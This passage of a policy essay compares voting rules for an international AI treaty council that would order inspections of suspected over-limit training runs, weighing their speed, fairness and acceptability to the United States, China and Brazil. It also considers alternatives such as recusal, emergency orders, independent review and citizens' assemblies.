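The elected council needs at least two days, one to seek consensus before voting and one for Brazil to open the site. Eight members can block the inspection by withholding support. The accuser has to convince governments that trade with Brazil and may not trust the accuser, so it may have to show its evidence to as many as 15 delegations. It could not share evidence from an ally without that ally's permission, under what intelligence services call the third-party rule. This rule for voting gives Brazil the least reason of the four to leave, since Brazil can stand for election to the council and may already have a neighbour on it.

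If only the three host states vote, any two can approve, so South Korea decides whenever the United States and China disagree. Brazil is less protected than under consensus, where one friendly power can block approval. France, Japan and other countries with ambitions in AI but too few models to vote would also give three competitors power over their companies.

Under the standing order, inspectors enter on day 11. The inspectorate can act before any government sees the evidence, although the council needs at least a summary to make meaningful use of its 12 hours. When all 15 members vote, the result is the same as under the elected council, because one side must have at least eight votes. The results can differ when governments abstain. If six members support the inspection, four oppose it and five abstain, the elected council refuses it, but it goes ahead under the standing order.

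### If the building is in the United States

If the same building were in the United States, the American government would vote no under two-state consensus, and the inspection would not happen. The run would cross the limit 13 days later. China could keep watching by satellite, and if its evidence were good enough, it might decide that the clause on protective actions lets it attack the building.

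A recusal rule would leave China as the only voter, so requiring unanimity would be the same as requiring a majority. China, having made the accusation, would assess its own evidence, approve its own request and send people into its rival's data centre. The only protections left to the United States would be its say over who is on the inspection team and the limit of 20 inspections a year. The United States would have the same power over a building in China, so it is hard to imagine either government signing this.

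A quota of inspections would be a more honest way to check a suspected breach. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared nuclear sites, without anyone's vote. A quota that covered undeclared buildings would be much more intrusive, and a government could use it to look around a competitor's laboratories. But both sides would know the number in advance, and neither would have to accept the other as a judge.

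The elected council could approve the inspection with eight of its other 14 members. The United States would then breach the treaty by refusing to admit inspectors, whereas under two-state consensus it could lawfully block the inspection with its vote. No inspectorate could force its way past American guards under any of these rules, so this legal difference is a large part of what the rules can offer. It is also why the United States might never ratify such a treaty. Without the United States, about three quarters of the world's advanced clusters would be outside the regime.

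The host-state rule treats the United States and China unequally because South Korea is an American ally. If the United States is recused, China and South Korea must both approve. If China is recused, the United States and its ally decide. China would notice this before signing. The result also depends heavily on the treaty's entry threshold. If it were ten models a year instead of five, South Korea would not qualify to vote, and the accused state's rival would again be the sole judge.

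Under the standing order, the United States has half a day to find eight governments willing to vote against the inspection; abstentions do not help it. If the American government obeys, this rule is the most likely of the four to get inspectors inside in time, and for the same reason it would be difficult to get through the Senate.

The percentages in the table use the same voting probabilities as before (0.9 for a justified inspection, 0.3 for an unjustified one) and assume that an accused state with a vote always opposes the inspection.

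| | Two-state consensus | Elected council | Host states | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block, site in Brazil | Either power | 8 of 15 withholding support | 2 of 3 | 8 of 15 voting against |
| Who can block, site in the US | The US alone | 7 of the other 14 withholding support | China or South Korea | 8 of 14 voting against |
| Shortest time to entry | 1 day after a vote with no deadline | 2 days | 1 day after the vote | 1 day |
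| Governments that see the evidence first | 2 | Up to 15 | 2 or 3 | None |
| Justified inspection approved, Brazil / US | 81% / 0% | Over 99.9% / over 99.9% | 97% / 81% | Over 99.9% / over 99.9% |
| Unjustified inspection approved, Brazil / US | 9% / 0% | 5% / 3% | 22% / 9% | 5% / 9% |
| Likeliest to leave or stay out | Chip-equipment suppliers | The US and China | China, and states just below the bar | The US and China |

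The two rules that work against any party are the ones the two most important parties would be most likely to reject. The percentages hold only if no party has left.

### Why let only a few states vote

Scher and colleagues give the fullest case for a very small council, partly on grounds of speed. That reason is convincing when the text itself has to change, since that may need line-by-line negotiation, but less convincing for inspections. In the hypothetical case, the council of 15 acts in two days because it has a timetable, while the council of two has no timetable and could take any amount of time. For inspections, deadlines and a rule about what happens when they pass matter more than the number of voters.

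Secrecy is another reason. An intelligence service is more willing to share evidence if fewer people will see it, and a leak about how it found one hidden site would help others to hide theirs. Limiting who sees the evidence protects the accuser but does little for a company under inspection, whose code may be most valuable to the two governments in the room. The November agreement also lets the United States and China interview AI researchers from other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations in those countries. A Brazilian developer would probably prefer an inspectorate that shared less information, even if it answered to more governments.

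The argument from consent is harder to answer. The treaty works only if the United States and China obey it, and neither is likely to join a body in which others can outvote it on its own security. Scher and colleagues expect other countries with large economies or armed forces, too, to join only if the agreement fits their interests. A treaty with fair voting but without the United States and China would cover perhaps a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

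This shows that the two powers need protection, but not that other states can do without it. A veto over inspections on their own soil might satisfy both governments, and it is much narrower than a veto over every inspection, training run and equipment sale in the world. The drafters could reply that each power also wants to stop the other from using the agency against its allies. That is probably true, but a majority vote among a wider group would also give some protection against this.

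Scher and colleagues point out another advantage of requiring consensus, which is that a council that needs both rivals to agree can't easily relax the limits when one of them comes under commercial pressure. The same rule makes it equally hard to tighten the limits after the first 30 days.

### Why not

The states most likely to be accused of a breach would hold the votes. If breaches happened in proportion to computing power, about four in five would be in the United States or China, and under two-state consensus the state concerned could block the inspection in all of those cases. The real share might be lower, since declared data centres would have inspectors or monitoring equipment and a cheat might prefer a country nobody was watching. In the European deficit cases, the worry was that governments liable to the same penalty would go easy on each other. The United States and China are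 rivals, so the greater danger is deadlock, or a bargain in which each ignores the other's secret site.

People in other countries also bear risks that they have no part in judging. Ho and colleagues argue that developers' actions in one jurisdiction will inevitably affect others, and that national regulation may not be enough to protect a state even inside its own borders. The Medicare break-in is a mild example. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve their members and "leave everyone else managing the consequences". In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore similarly objects to "a couple of governments deciding on behalf of everyone else".

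A defender of the small council can answer that bearing a risk doesn't make a state able to reduce it. Australians are safer with a two-member council that stops dangerous training than with a 190-member conference that doesn't. That reply is fair only if the council restrains its own members, which is the two-state rule's weakest point.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants wider participation to begin with the evidence. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts a G7 meeting of leaders and technology executives with the UN's scientific panel on AI. All 193 UN members approved the panel's creation, and its 40 members come from different regions. A panel like that could help governments without a vote to check what the powers tell them about the risks, but it couldn't tell them what is inside a particular building,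 and it has no power to order a search.

Excluded countries might also build their own systems outside the regime. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers, and a government that can afford a large data centre could easily afford 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would answer with export controls. That answer is strong while one company makes nearly all the leading chips, but it gets weaker as Huawei sells more chips of its own and developers learn to do the same work with fewer. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of world capacity as small but growing. Excluded countries' willingness to tolerate their exclusion may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now.

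### Changing how the votes count

Recusal is easy to write into a treaty, but it works only if enough reasonably impartial voters remain. It changes almost nothing in a council of 15 that decides by majority, while in a council of two it leaves one member to prosecute the other. It also loses the consent of any power that joined because it could block cases against itself.

A **reverse majority**, as in the standing order, lets enforcement proceed when governments would rather say nothing than vote against a powerful state. But it relies more on whoever issues the orders. Both powers would fight over who heads the inspectorate, and a bad appointment could do more damage than a bad council member. A simple majority should be enough to reject an order, because many unjustified measures survive when rejection takes two thirds.

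**Expiring emergency orders** let someone act before the voting states agree. In the hypothetical case, a 30-day order to switch off the chips would give inspectors time to establish what they were doing. MIRI's drafters already use a 30-day limit for emergency changes to the training limits, though not for orders against a particular site. After 30 days the ordinary voting rule applies, and under two-state consensus a state friendly to the accused can simply withhold its agreement until the order expires. The developer may not mind the wait, because if the cost of training a given model falls tenfold every two years, a month's delay makes the same run about 9 per cent cheaper. An innocent company with customers would lose a month's business, so the treaty would need a compensation fund and a ban on reissuing the order without new evidence.

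A **second majority** would require approval from the parties without a council seat. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of backing an unjustified penalty against Brazil, whose company competes with theirs. Together they approve 25 per cent of such penalties. If the other parties must also agree, and vote as a single bloc with a 30 per cent chance of approving an unjustified penalty, the share falls to 7.5 per cent. The share of justified penalties that pass also falls, from 81 to 73 per cent.

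That tradeoff seems good for penalties but poor for inspections, because consulting well over 100 governments takes time and makes it nearly impossible to keep a search secret. A treaty could let the small council order inspections itself and consult the wider membership only about what follows, such as confiscating chips or cutting off supplies. The United States or China could still use a veto. The arrangement would protect states outside the council from its decisions, but give them no power to act against its members.

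### Seats, courts and side benefits

**Seats earned by stated criteria** would let countries without a vote see how to get one. But the criteria would be hard to choose, because each favours different countries. Counting notable models favours South Korea, counting computing power favours the United States by a huge margin, and counting control over the chip supply favours the Netherlands and Taiwan, though Taiwan can't take a seat. Counting models would also work against a treaty meant to restrain model-building, since a government could earn a vote by building them.

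A better criterion might be contribution to enforcement, such as supplying trained inspectors, running a competent testing institute or policing chip exports. This resembles the research test in Antarctica, where Canada's stalled application is a reason to measure contributions with figures that anyone can check. The criterion would still favour rich countries, and publishing it can make the list of voters grow faster than existing voters would choose.

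**Independent review** means a court or a panel of specialists that can cancel an order and award compensation. Review makes more sense after an inspection, with a decision due before any emergency order expires, because review beforehand would use up much of the 13 days. Brazil would benefit considerably, because its disputes would no longer end at a council where its opponent may hold a veto. Someone would have to appoint the reviewers, who would need to see intelligence and trade secrets. They could rule that an inspection of an American site was lawful, but they could not force anyone to let the inspectors in.

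**Guaranteed access to AI services** would compensate non-voting parties for not having a vote. Ho and colleagues speculate that sharing advanced AI and its benefits could give states a reason to accept a common regime. They also note that useful systems may have dangerous uses and that many countries lack the infrastructure and trained people to use them. Someone would have to pay for the access, and most of the computing power belongs to five American companies whose government could order them to stop providing it. If the voting states can switch the service off during a disagreement, losing access becomes another penalty they can vote to impose. Access would be worth more to a non-voting party if only an independent finding of breach could end it.

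### A citizens' assembly

Landemore would involve ordinary people as well as governments, in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third and slowest stage would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

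Some of this is clearly feasible. Landemore notes that Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week in 2025, and that Meta brought together about 6,500 people from 32 countries for online deliberation in 2022. She also acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity, and that a comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. The companies, including OpenAI, which took 83 days to tell Australia about Medicare, would also be collecting public opinion on how strictly they themselves should be governed.

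Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe the race as a stag hunt in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In a stag hunt, everyone does best by cooperating but settles for less if they expect others to desert. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each power, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections help by raising that estimate. Landemore and Tang add that the players need a witness they all believe, and doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government. A council of the two rivals has a similar problem, since neither is a neutral witness to the other's conduct.

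No assembly could decide whether to search a building with 13 days left. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* offers a more realistic division of work, in which an assembly sets limits on emergency action in advance and later reviews whether officials acted legitimately. The assembly might decide how much evidence should justify a forced shutdown, and publish a judgement on the Brazilian case a year later. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that people are already setting up a permanent global assembly, at first to work on climate change.

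The full version would take years and need public money in every participating country. Its conclusions would not be legally binding. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments that ignore it still face some consequences. She expects governments that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. But only the governments and companies that control the chips can withhold them, so the assembly would depend for its penalties on the states it was supposed to check.
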